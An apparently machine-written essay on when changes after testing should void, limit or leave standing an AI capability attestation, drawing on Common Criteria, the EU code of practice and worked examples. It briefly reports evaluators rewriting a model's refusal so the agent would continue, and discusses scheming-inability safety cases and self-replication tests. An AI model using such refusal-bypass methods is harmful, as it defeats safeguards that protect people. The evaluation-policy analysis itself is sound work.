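# When changes after testing should void or limit an AI capability attestation

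## What a capability attestation claims and how it goes out of date

A capability attestation is a signed statement by an evaluator that a named AI system did, or did not, show a stated capability under stated test conditions. The capabilities are mostly dangerous ones, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, or running and copying itself without human help. The word "attestation" comes from product testing and certification. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for the field's vocabulary, defines it as issuing a statement that something has been shown to meet specified requirements. Under the standard, such a statement gives no legal guarantee by itself.

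A company may attest to its own product, but an outsider is usually meant to sign an AI capability attestation. The signer may be a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, or a private evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own. Most of those who rely on the attestation cannot run the tests themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists users, insurers, investors and policymakers among them.

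Evaluators often keep tests secret for good reasons. A question about how to enhance a pathogen is itself hazardous when accompanied by a worked answer. Developers also have trade secrets and security measures to protect, and published tests tend to end up in the training data of later models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, proposes attestations as a solution. The developer leaves the hazardous details out of its public report, shows them to an independent party, and publishes that party's statement instead. This already happens in part, since several developers share evaluation details with national AI safety institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). Without an outside signature, readers have only the developer's word. *Beyond Training* (2026)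 treats that signature as the difference between a report and an attestation, and finds that none of three cloud vendors with model-evaluation services cryptographically signs the results.

If the test is secret, however, the reader cannot rerun it when the model changes or look at the questions to judge whether the change matters. The reader has only the statement and whatever conditions the evaluator wrote into it.

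### The score and the inference

Suppose an evaluator signs the following attestation. On 1 March, a named version of a model solved 12% of a secret set of tasks. The model had a web browser and a code interpreter, and the testers spent 40 hours on elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance the model is capable of. Before the test, the evaluator had set a danger threshold of 30%, and any score below it would count as strong evidence that the model lacks the capability.

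Barring a mistake in the test, nothing that happens afterwards can make the 12% result false. But most readers of an attestation want to know whether the system on sale today is dangerous. They infer this from the result by assuming that today's system is the same as the one from 1 March, and that inference can go out of date. The ISO/IEC vocabulary has separate terms for the two tasks: "verification" can confirm claims about results already obtained, while "validation" can confirm that a claim is plausible for an intended future use.

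An audit result can go out of date within a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) describes such a result as a dated claim about an object that the provider controls, and followed one set of results for 13 months. The study asked four language models to decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in traits such as gender, origin and university. A year after the first round, providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn another from the access route Facchini used. The fourth was still available under its original name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth.

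Facchini distinguishes "version drift", where the provider changes how it serves the same model (its safety filters or default settings, for example), from "product drift", where the name comes to refer to a different model or to none. These were fairness tests, so they are weak evidence of how far a dangerous capability would move, and a shift of one fifth would still leave a 12% score far below 30%. But capability results can go out of date in the same way, because the model or the way it is served can change under the same name, and the old result won't show that this has happened.

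### What exactly cannot do it?

The 12% matters because it supports an inability claim, meaning a claim that a system *cannot* do something dangerous rather than that it will refuse to. Testers take care to distinguish the two. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes how, when a model declined a task in METR's early experiments, a human overseer changed "I cannot complete this task" to "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the model continue.

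An inability claim applies to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) only in combination with particular tools, a scaffold, a computing budget, testers of a certain skill, and limits on who may modify the model. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools, keep notes or work with copies of itself. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report much of this, including the exact version, the active safeguards, the tools and scaffold, and the limits on time and text. The version, safeguards, tools, scaffold and budget together make up the *tested configuration*. If the tested version differs from the one on sale, McCaslin and colleagues also want an estimate of the difference in capability, though they concede that there is no well-established method for producing one. That is a large part of why it is hard to decide when an attestation has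 expired.

Even careful work can leave unclear exactly which system a claim covers. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use) for the claim that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its scaffolds, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. A reader who does not know which components the claim covers cannot tell whether the system has changed since the claim was made.

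Five kinds of change come up again and again, and each mainly alters one part of the combination.

| Change after the test | Part of the claim it alters | In the 12% example |
|---|---|---|
| Further post-training (training after the main run) by the developer | The weights | The developer ships an update under the same name, and nobody has tested the new weights |
| Fine-tuning access | Who may modify the model | Customers may now train the model further on their own data |
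| New tools or scaffold | Tools and scaffold, often with a bigger computing budget | The model gains a scientific database and can hand work to copies of itself |
| Better elicitation | The testers' skill | A later team gets more out of the same weights than 40 hours did |
| Weight release | Who may modify the model: now anyone | Strangers download the parameters, set their own computing budget, and the developer cannot recall anything |

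Offering customers fine-tuning access alters the attestation's claim even before any of them uses it. The developer's own copy of the weights may be identical to the tested one, but if the evaluator assumed that outsiders could not retrain the model, that assumption no longer holds.

### Changes in the system and changes in what testers know

With better elicitation, testers get more out of a system that hasn't changed, so the developer has nothing to announce. If a later team gets 35% from the same model with the same tools and budget, the model could have scored 35% on 1 March too. The inability claim was wrong from the start, even though the testers who got 12% measured it honestly.

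*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the assumptions that can fail this way. Evaluators must have thought of all the relevant routes to harm. The test tasks must be good enough proxies that a model that fails them would also fail at the real tasks. The testers must have drawn out the model's full ability. A new discovery can show that any of these assumptions is false, even if the system has not changed. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that if developers cannot justify the assumptions, nobody should infer anything beyond the specific tests. By that standard, some inability claims were never justified, so they cannot go out of date.

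Barnett and Thiergart are less pessimistic about testing for misuse by people than about testing for harm that AI systems cause on their own. For misuse, testers need to get more out of the model than malicious users could, and they can if they have privileges that users lack, such as fine-tuning and a version without safety training. For an autonomous system, testers must get close to the true limit of what the model can do, and Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to show that they have. I find the misuse argument persuasive as far as it goes, but testers lose some of their advantage if the developer later gives customers fine-tuning access, one of the privileges that made the test convincing.

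A new scaffold changes the product if the developer ships it, but not if an outsider builds it on the developer's paid API. In the second case, the model and scaffold together can still do things nobody tested. Someone who checks only the developer's change log would miss the outsider's scaffold, because the log covers only the developer's own updates.

### Void, limit, stand

After a change, an attestation is *void* if it no longer supports any claim about the present system, and *limited* if it supports a narrower claim than before. It *stands* if it still supports the original claim as well as it did before.

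Changes after testing can limit or void the attestation even though the 12% result remains true of the model that was tested. If the developer only redesigns the billing page, the attestation stands. If the developer opens fine-tuning to a group of approved customers and keeps the original model available to everybody else, the attestation is limited to the original model, as used by people who cannot retrain it. If the developer replaces the original weights with heavily retrained ones, the attestation is void unless somebody can show why the old result is still evidence about the new weights.

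Certifiers use similar categories. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an issuer can suspend a statement temporarily, for all or part of its scope, or withdraw it altogether. But suspension and withdrawal are actions the issuer takes, while "void" and "limited" describe what the evidence supports. An attestation can therefore be void for months while it is still on a website and nobody has withdrawn it.

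*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposal for keeping AI test evidence current, starts from the same principle that evidence supports a claim only for the configuration, conditions and period that produced it. The scheme grades each change as no effect, review, retest or invalid, based on the size of the change and how heavily the evidence depends on the changed part. Nobody has tested whether this improves decisions. The "retest" grade is still a useful idea because it limits the attestation by use and time while a new test is pending. Until a deadline, the old evidence may support an existing permission, but nobody may use it to grant a new one.

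### GPT-4 in 2023

The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023 differed from the versions that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had tested. OpenAI had given several early versions to ARC, whose evaluation team later became METR, and ARC tested whether they could copy themselves and acquire resources without help. It put the model in a simple loop that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether this program, running on a cloud server with a little money and an account with a language model service, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust. In preliminary experiments, ARC found the early versions ineffective at this.

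OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with the model, reports that ARC could not fine-tune the model and did not have the final version. The final version could take in more text at once and in some cases solved problems better, and OpenAI acknowledged that these improvements were relevant to the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. A reliable judgement about the released model would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning. This was a developer's summary of an outside test, not a signed attestation, but anyone who read it in March 2023 had to decide, as a reader of an attestation does, how far the test results applied to the released model.

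In a follow-up later that year, Kinniment and colleagues ran four agents on twelve tasks, from finding a password in a file system to carrying out a complete phishing attack. Two of the agents had nearly the same scaffold, but one used an early version of GPT-4 and the other used the released version. The released version completed a few more tasks, but was still far from being able to survive and spread on its own. I would not put much weight on the difference, because the study made 48 runs, which works out to one per agent and task. Kinniment and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have caused the improvement, but the released version also had a longer context (it could take in more text), which may account for some of it.

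So the early result could not support a reliable judgement about the released model, even though the reassuring conclusion someone might have drawn from it turned out to be right. "Void" means that a claim is unsupported, and an unsupported claim may still be true. Kinniment and colleagues' new conclusion was that casual users were highly unlikely to get near the danger level *without access to fine-tuning*, so it stops covering users once they have that access.

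### Three views and four questions

Few people who write about this want attestations that last forever. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse automatically when their key assumptions fail. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case ask for a justified period of validity, and for an account of what observed behaviour would make the case invalid. The disagreement is over what should end an attestation, and there are three main views:

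- Any change to the tested system suspends the attestation until someone re-tests, as with a live certificate.
- Only a material change counts, meaning one large enough to undermine the reasoning behind the attestation; the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a list of grounds in this spirit.
- The evaluator should build a safety margin into the test and give the attestation an end date, so that ordinary changes in the meantime do not matter.

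Some of this is a disagreement about how much delay a given risk is worth. Much of it, though, turns on four questions of fact:

1. How much can further training, by the developer or by customers with fine-tuning access, raise a score like 12%? If a small tweak can sometimes carry a model past 30%, it is dangerous to wave small tweaks through as immaterial.
2. How much can tools, scaffolds and better elicitation add to unchanged weights, and can anyone predict the amount? A margin is only as good as the estimate of what it has to absorb.
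3. Can any inability claim survive the release of a model's weights, when strangers can make all of these changes at once and the developer cannot take the model back?
4. Can evaluators notice changes, and re-test before the next one arrives? If they cannot re-test that fast, suspension after every change would leave almost no attestation in force. If they cannot see the changes at all, they depend on the developer to report the material ones.

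## The view that any change to the tested system suspends the attestation

Anyone who relies on an old test result after the system has changed is assuming that the change didn't matter. On the strictest of the three views, the attestation is suspended until someone shows that the change didn't matter or re-tests the system. During the suspension, nobody should rely on the attestation, even though it hasn't been declared false.

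The best argument for this strict rule is that nobody can yet tell in advance which small changes matter. Brundage and colleagues warn that even changes that look modest can materially alter how easily people can misuse a system. Their examples include enabling one new tool, relaxing a filter threshold, and sending some users' requests to a different model at certain times of day. None of these changes the tested model's weights, so a developer who judged changes by the amount of retraining would dismiss them all.

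If the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect, someone has to argue each case. Under the strict view, that job falls to whoever wants to keep using the old result. This is usually the developer, who knows what it changed, can pay for tests, and profits from the attestation. The reader has never seen the secret test and so can't check whether the result still holds. Suspending an attestation that was still valid causes a delay and a re-test. It is more serious to leave one in force after the model has gained a dangerous capability, because customers, insurers and regulators then continue, without warning, to rely on a false claim that the model lacks it.

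However, the rule applies only when the system changes, so it doesn't cover the case where better elicitation shows that the inability claim was wrong all along.

### Live certification

Brundage and colleagues avoid this problem by tying the certificate to its assumptions, which can fail even when the product stays the same. Under their proposal, "live certification", the auditor first records what the conclusion depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how the developer deploys the system, and what would count as a material change. Somebody then has to keep that record current, and the developer should warn the auditor about upcoming changes. When a material change occurs, the certificate is flagged or drops to a lower status until the auditor has reviewed it. Auditors can also give certificates a time limit, which works even when nobody notices a change.

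The reviews run at three speeds, because the things a conclusion depends on change at different rates:

- **Periodic.** Once or twice a year, auditors look closely at slow-moving parts of the company, such as its governance, its safety culture and its procedure for approving releases.
- **Event-triggered.** A training run, a release, a round of post-training or a serious incident sets off its own review.
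- **Continuous.** Automated monitoring logs changes in configuration, in the behaviour of the API and in how people use the system, and raises an alert when something departs from what the auditor certified.

In the 12% example, an automated check would raise an alert if the developer gave the model a tool that it lacked on 1 March. After a new round of post-training, the evaluator would return for a review. Once or twice a year, the evaluator would check whether the developer's release procedure catches such changes and whether 40 hours of elicitation still seems like enough. Brundage and colleagues add that the frequency of review should depend on risk and uncertainty, so a part of the company that changes slowly might still need frequent review if a failure there would be serious.

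This proposal stops short of the strict view because it counts only "material" changes, and Brundage and colleagues admit that nobody has settled what "material" means. Financial auditors have thresholds for materiality, but there is no consensus on what should trigger re-certification for AI, including how large a change in capability would have to be. They also point out that AI developers may update their systems far more often than companies in other regulated industries, and that behaviour can shift subtly or gradually. A defender of the strict view would reply that this is why every change should count. Until "material" is defined, a certificate that lapses only on material changes will in practice lapse when the developer decides that a change is material.

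Automatic downgrading is also some way off. Brundage and colleagues place it at the third of their four levels of assurance, which requires a multi-year engagement, full access to the company's models and extensive monitoring. They guess, with very high uncertainty, that this could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought it might be possible by early 2027 if significant investment began soon. The level they considered achievable then is a test lasting a few weeks, in which the auditor takes most of what the company says at face value. Such a test would not detect later changes, so its attestation needs an end date or a developer who reports changes honestly.

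### How Common Criteria handles new versions

Security certifiers have long had to deal with changing products. Under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, a laboratory tests the product, a national authority issues a certificate, and the other member countries recognise it.

A certificate can be specific to a single build. Common Criteria's public list, *Certified Products* (2024), has one certificate for version 16.0.4025.1 of Microsoft's SQL Server 2022 database, from September 2023, and another for version 16.0.4105.2, from May 2024. The newer version's certificate is for a lower level of evaluation, so a buyer who assumed that the older certificate carried over would have credited the newer version with more scrutiny than its own certificate records.

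When a developer changes a certified product, the new version is not covered automatically. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), the rules from the standard's development board, offers two ways to cover it:

1. In *maintenance*, the developer writes an impact analysis that lists every change and works out which of the original evidence each one affects. It also runs regression tests, which check that things that used to work still do. If the national authority agrees that the changes are minor, it adds the new version to the existing certificate.
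2. In *re-evaluation*, an independent evaluator examines the new version and the authority issues a new certificate. This is for major changes, and for any case where the developer can't show, or chooses not to show, that the changes leave the original assurance intact.

So the developer has the burden of proof, as under the strict view, but can often meet it without a full re-test. This arrangement is the most useful one AI evaluators could borrow from Common Criteria.

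CCDB has a third process, *re-assessment*, for a product that hasn't changed but faces new methods of attack. Maintenance gives no assurance against those attacks. The AI equivalent would be testing the same model again with better elicitation.

#### A minor change

*Assurance Continuity Maintenance Report for Information Security Corporation CertAgent/Dhuma v8.0* (2025), from the US certification scheme CCEVS, covers an update to software that issues digital certificates, the files computers use to prove their identity. The developer had added a button for deleting mistaken requests and changed the colour of a banner. It had also fixed a fault that occasionally put wrong dates into certificates under heavy load, and a vulnerability that might have let attackers run malicious scripts on some of the software's web pages.

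The developer checked the date fix by sending the software more than a million requests of each of four kinds. It also searched a public database for known weaknesses in the software's libraries and found none that applied. It then rated the changes as minor, both individually and together. The impact analysis is dated 7 March 2025 and the maintenance report 10 March, so the final paperwork can be quick. A later report on the Common Criteria portal treats two further updates, including fixes for published vulnerabilities, the same way.

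#### A major change

Suppose the same developer adds a new security function, and so changes the list of security requirements the product claims to meet. Under CCDB's rules, that is normally a major change, and the authority won't add the new version to the old certificate. An independent evaluator uses the impact analysis, if there is one, to find the parts that haven't changed, reuses the earlier results for those, and tests the rest. The authority then issues a new certificate, and the new version becomes the baseline for judging later changes.

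#### Drawing the line

CCDB admits that there is no fixed method for telling minor changes from major ones. A change to a tiny part of a product can have far-reaching effects on its assurance, and a bug fix can be minor or major. Certifiers are still working on this distinction, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, offers practical examples to help with it in *Guidelines on assurance continuity* (2025).

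A series of minor changes can also add up to a major one. IPA, which runs Japan's scheme, therefore asks developers to compare each new version with the originally certified version as well as the previous one. An AI developer that compared each weekly update only with the previous week's could end up with a model very different from the tested one without ever making a large change.

The comparison with AI has a serious weakness. Software developers can usually identify the code they changed and the functions that depend on it, but a short round of fine-tuning can shift weights throughout a model, and nobody can list the capabilities that depend on those weights. An impact analysis for new weights would therefore have to rest mostly on tests, which would reduce the savings that make maintenance attractive.

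#### How long a certificate lasts

Common Criteria certificates used to last indefinitely unless someone withdrew them. Since June 2019, a certificate lasts five years by default and then moves to an archive. CCDB's *Certificate validity* (2021) says a certificate is "technically valid" only on the day it is issued, because nobody can predict new attacks. It calls the rest of the five years "administrative validity", a compromise between the needs of certifiers and those of business. A successful re-assessment, if published, can renew the certificate.

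The 2021 rules generally allowed maintenance for two years after certification. According to the version history in CCDB's *保証継続* (2024), the Japanese translation of version 3.1, developers can now apply until the original certificate expires. Five years would be far too long for an AI model, but the distinction between the two kinds of validity is worth keeping. An end date on a capability attestation marks when readers should stop using it, but is not evidence that the claim stays true until then.

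### The case against suspending every time

If a developer updates its system every week and a re-test takes three weeks, applying the rule strictly would keep the attestation suspended permanently. Readers would soon stop looking at it, because the status wouldn't show whether the developer had redesigned the billing page or retrained the model. Brundage and colleagues themselves want auditors to avoid "over-reactivity".

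Strict rules could also discourage safety fixes, because a developer that loses its attestation whenever it repairs something has a reason to put off the repair. New Zealand's government security manual shows how this might happen. Under the manual, which is published by the signals intelligence agency GCSB, government agencies must not patch "high assurance" products without specific direction from GCSB, which assesses the patch first. The stated reason is the threats these products face and the value of the classified information they protect. The EU's regulation on Common Criteria certificates lists a change that resolves an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a *major* change, which should require re-evaluation. The fixes users most need can therefore face the most procedure, though this doesn't prove that certification has made products less secure, since a hasty patch can also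 do damage.

One response is to drop expiry. *Certificate Validity*, from the hardware and software certification scheme PSA Certified, explains that the scheme's certificates never expire and that readers should allow for confidence diminishing over time. That is reasonable when readers can judge the effect of a change, but readers of an attestation about a secret AI test usually can't.

Another option is to examine the developer's patching process in advance. The technical specification TS 9569 (ISO, 2023) adds patch management to the initial Common Criteria evaluation. Before signing, an AI evaluator could similarly check how the developer tests and records its updates. Later updates would still need review, but the evaluator would have better grounds for trusting the developer's account of them.

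The objection is also weaker for inability claims than it seems. If the evaluator tested the model with its safety filters switched off, the 12% figure didn't depend on the filters, so the developer can tighten them without affecting the attestation. This doesn't apply to safety fixes that retrain the model, because they change the weights.

### Three statuses instead of a switch

The best reply to the objection is to give the attestation more than two settings. Brundage and colleagues already allow for a certificate that is flagged while a review is pending, and a workable version needs only three statuses:

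| Status | When it applies | What readers may do |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Every recorded assumption still holds | Rely on the attestation within its stated scope |
| Flagged | Something has changed, and nobody has yet worked out whether it matters | Continue existing uses until a deadline, but start no new ones |
| Suspended | A central assumption has failed, or the deadline has passed | Treat the present system as untested |

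The rule for flagged attestations is the one Srivastava proposes for evidence awaiting a re-test. The deadline is essential because without it, a developer could leave an attestation flagged for a year, and readers would learn to treat "flagged" as "valid". The deadline keeps the burden of proof where the strict view puts it, while still letting a developer ship an urgent safety fix the day it is ready.

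Flagging an attestation after some changes instead of suspending it gives up part of the strict view, because somebody has to judge which changes are material enough to suspend it at once. But the evaluator doesn't have to get this exactly right at first, because a doubtful change still leads to a flag and a deadline.

Suppose the secret test in the 12% example had 200 tasks. The model solved 24, and the 30% danger threshold would be 60. On 20 March the developer ships a minor patch that stops the code interpreter from timing out on long jobs. The strict rule suspends the attestation that day, and a three-week re-test can't restore it before 10 April. If the developer ships another patch on 27 March, the re-test will cover a version that is no longer on sale.

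Under the graded rule, the attestation is flagged and the evaluator reviews the logs from 1 March. Suppose the interpreter timed out in 10 of the 176 failed tasks. Even if the patch turned all 10 into successes, the model would have solved 34 tasks, or 17%. The evaluator should also look for tasks where the model avoided long jobs after an early timeout, and allow for random variation between runs. If the total stays well below 60, the evaluator can remove the flag without running new tests.

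That reasoning works because the patch could affect only certain tasks. If the developer had fine-tuned the model instead, even briefly, any of the 176 failures might now be a success. The evaluator couldn't rule that out from the logs, so it would have to run new tests before the deadline or let the attestation lapse.

The evaluator also has to add up the possible effects of successive patches. Suppose two more patches follow, and each could affect another 15 failed tasks. Either one alone would raise the maximum number of tasks the model could have solved to 39, which would not require a re-test. All three patches together raise it to 64, or 32%, so the evaluator has to re-test after the third patch even though it could affect no more tasks than the second.

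## The view that only material changes count

Under the second view, readers can keep relying on an attestation until a *material* change undermines the reasoning behind it, and nobody has to clear a flag after every patch.

Most updates have nothing to do with dangerous capabilities. Improving a model's French, for example, gives no reason to think it can now help design a pathogen. Serious tests also take weeks. The severe-risks chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. A team working at that pace can finish about 12 a year. Suppose the developer ships an update every week, and only two of the 52 change the risk. Picking 12 updates at random gives the team about a 5% chance of testing both. If it can recognise the two in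 advance, it will test both and have most of the year left for harder questions, such as whether its elicitation is good enough.

This view also covers the case the strict rule misses, because better elicitation by a later team can be material even when the developer has changed nothing.

Everything then depends on whether somebody can tell which changes are material.

### Grounds for a new assessment under the EU code

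Signing the code is voluntary, and is one way for developers of the most advanced models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI explained in July 2026 how its safety work lines up with the code. Before releasing a model, a signatory writes a "Model Report" explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. It sends the report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on these models.

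Under Measure 7.6 of the code, the developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined". The measure gives five examples of such grounds:

- A condition has come about that the developer itself had named as one that would end the justification.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or opportunities to act have changed materially or are about to, such as through further post-training, more tools or more inference compute (the computing power a model uses while it works on a task).
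- People use the model, or build it into other software, in a materially different way.
- A serious incident or a near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- Test methods have materially improved, or something else suggests that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

This is a developer's report about its own model, but the grounds carry over easily to an attestation, because both documents depend on inferring from test results that a model is safe now. The list includes better elicitation, scaffolds that outsiders build, and events at other companies. If a rival's similar model helps somebody carry out an attack, the evaluator who signed the 12% attestation has a reason to review it.

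After a surprise, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" to update its report. But if the developer deliberately makes a material change and intends to put it on the market, it must finish a full risk assessment first. This rule is stricter than the graded scheme in the previous section, under which a developer could ship an update and continue existing uses while the attestation was flagged. The full report can still reach the AI Office up to 15 business days after it was due if the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith and the developer provides an interim version without delay.

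Even in a full assessment, the developer can keep any part of the earlier assessment that is still appropriate, much as a Common Criteria evaluator reuses results for the unchanged parts of a product.

### When a new version is close enough to an old one

Appendix 2 of the code has a test for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The developer picks a *safe reference model* that has gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must know this model well enough to make the comparison, including its architecture, capabilities and safeguards. A model that was on the market before the code came out in July 2025 can also serve without having had a full assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Few new frontier models will benefit from this exception, because few will score as low as a model from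 2025.

The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. On light-weight, state-of-the-art benchmarks of both general and risk-specific capabilities, the new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
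3. No known difference between the models, and nothing else, gives reasonable grounds to expect a material increase in risk.

A model that passes needs no independent external evaluation for that risk. If it passes for every risk identified, the developer also doesn't have to make the six-monthly report updates that the code otherwise requires for its most capable models. Campos, in the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, calls the clause "pretty broad ranging" and gives it as one reason the code focuses on frontier models. The clause applies the argument about scarce testers, since it lets outside evaluators spend their time on models with new capabilities.

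The benchmark condition is the most useful part for attestations because it replaces some of the argument about materiality with a measurement. But the measurement is coarse. Suppose a biology benchmark has 500 questions and the reference model gets 45% of them right. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, the scores have to differ by about six percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation. A real improvement of four points would often be mistaken for chance variation, though comparing the two models question by question would help. Three such improvements in a row would add up to 12 points, so the developer needs to compare each version with the original reference, as under Japan's Common Criteria scheme. The requirement that a reference model has completed the full assessment encourages developers to do this.

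A benchmark can also be too easy. If both models score 97%, the result is no evidence that they are equally good at anything harder.

A reference model can lose its status, for example because better elicitation shows that it was more dangerous than previously thought. The developer of any model that relied on comparison with it then has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. That is a long time for a model that gets weekly updates. The grounds in Measure 7.6 still apply in the meantime, so a developer with reason to think that its own model is dangerous too can't simply wait. Otherwise, it can keep the model on sale for those six months without the outside test it skipped because of the comparison.

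### Three updates to the 12% example

In the 12% example, the model solved 24 of 200 secret tasks, and the danger threshold is 60. Suppose, for illustration, that the tasks concern biological weapons and the developer now plans three updates.

#### Shorter answers

The developer trains the model a little further so that it answers more briefly. This changes the weights, which is enough to suspend the attestation under the strict rule. Under the EU test, the developer runs its benchmarks and finds that the general knowledge score has risen from 61.0% to 61.3% and the biology score has fallen from 45.1% to 44.8%. The training data contained no biology, and nobody can think of a new route to harm. The new version therefore counts as similarly safe, and an evaluator could reasonably let the attestation stand.

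Under the graded rule in the previous section, even a brief fine-tune required a re-test. Running cheap benchmarks is a compromise between repeating the secret test and not re-testing at all. They are a poor substitute for the secret test when the score is close to the threshold, but at 12% the model is far below it.

#### A scientific database and copies of itself

Next the developer gives the model a scientific database and lets it hand work to copies of itself. The weights are the same, so if the developer runs the benchmarks on the bare model, the scores will be the same and the developer may conclude that nothing has changed. That would misuse the test, because it compares versions, and the code defines a model with different tools as a different *version*. Measure 7.6 also lists more tools among its examples.

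The full assessment therefore comes before release, with the new tools switched on. Suppose the model now solves 46 tasks, or 23%. That is still below the threshold, but the evaluator needs to sign a new attestation for the new configuration. If some customers keep the old product, the old attestation is limited to them.

#### Fine-tuning for customers

Finally, the developer lets customers train the model on their own data. The weights and tools are unchanged, and every benchmark score is identical. The update still fails the first condition, because someone could now cause the harm in a different way, by training the model on laboratory protocols and then asking it for help.

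Under the code, testers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model. If the testers on 1 March didn't fine-tune the model, they no longer match those people, and the old result can't support a claim about customers who fine-tune it. If they did fine-tune it, at least as well as a determined customer could, the 12% already allows for the change, and opening fine-tuning access may not be material. So readers need to know what the original testers did to judge whether a change is material, which is a serious problem when the test is secret.

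### Where other laws draw the line

Lawmakers have drawn similar lines elsewhere, mostly to settle who owes what paperwork.

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank whose members include technology companies, explains the Act's definition of a "substantial modification". Such a modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan for in its initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

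The second threshold applies to people who modify somebody else's general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), they take on a provider's legal duties only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses the computing power spent on the modification as an indicator of such a change, and sets the threshold at a third of the computing power used for the original training.

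California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models. It covers the release of a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one (quoted in Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

| Rule | What crosses the line | What follows | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Anything that materially undermines the developer's justification | A full risk assessment, before release if the change is deliberate | Voluntary |
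| AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change to compliance or purpose | A new conformity assessment | Postponed to late 2027 or 2028 |
| Commission guidelines | An outsider's modification that uses over a third of the original training compute | The modifier becomes a provider | Not binding, but the Commission bases enforcement on them |
| California's SB 53 | Release of a substantially modified frontier model | A public transparency report | In effect since 1 January 2026 |

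The postponement came with an amendment to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The high-risk definition measures every change against the initial assessment, an approach worth borrowing for capability attestations. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no such baseline, but an attestation can provide one if it records the tested configuration in enough detail. The definition does leave hard cases open. In one of CERRE's examples, the vendor of a recruitment tool replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one, and whether this is a substantial modification depends on what the first assessment anticipated. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities could not leave that question open, because the old test provides no direct evidence about the new model.

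SB 53 triggers only the publication of a report, which is much less demanding than a re-test. All frontier developers must publish the report, which includes the release date, supported languages and intended uses, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), the framework must cover the criteria that would trigger updates and required disclosures. Each large developer therefore sets its own criteria in writing, which at least lets outsiders compare them across companies and check whether each company follows its own.

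#### The trouble with counting compute

The one-third rule would be a bad rule for attestations, though it is the only one of the four with a number in it. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so the threshold is about a third of the original amount of data. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read), an outsider would have to fine-tune on 5 trillion to reach it. A customer who fine-tunes on 100 million tokens of laboratory protocols would reach one fifty-thousandth of the threshold.

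New tools and scaffolds use no training compute, so a rule of this kind doesn't cover them. The rule also doesn't apply to the original developer. Under the guidelines, everything the developer does to a model after the main training run begins, whether before or after release, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer must keep assessing the risks, so this is not a loophole in the Act. But two versions with very different abilities can legally be the same model, so a reader can't assume that an old test result covers both.

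The Commission could fairly reply that the threshold serves a different purpose, which is to decide which outsiders must take on a provider's duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes it as deliberately high, so that most people who adapt a model escape those duties. The guidelines call compute an imperfect proxy for capability and acknowledge that few modifications currently reach the threshold. They justify it partly on the grounds that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones. Before opening access in the third update above, the developer therefore has to assess what customers could do with fine-tuning, because nobody will assess each customer's model afterwards.

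### Agreeing on changes in advance

Developers and assessors can settle some questions of materiality before the first release. Under *Article 43* of the AI Act (European Commission online copy), a change to a high-risk system that continues to learn after release is not a substantial modification if the provider specified it at the initial assessment and documented it.

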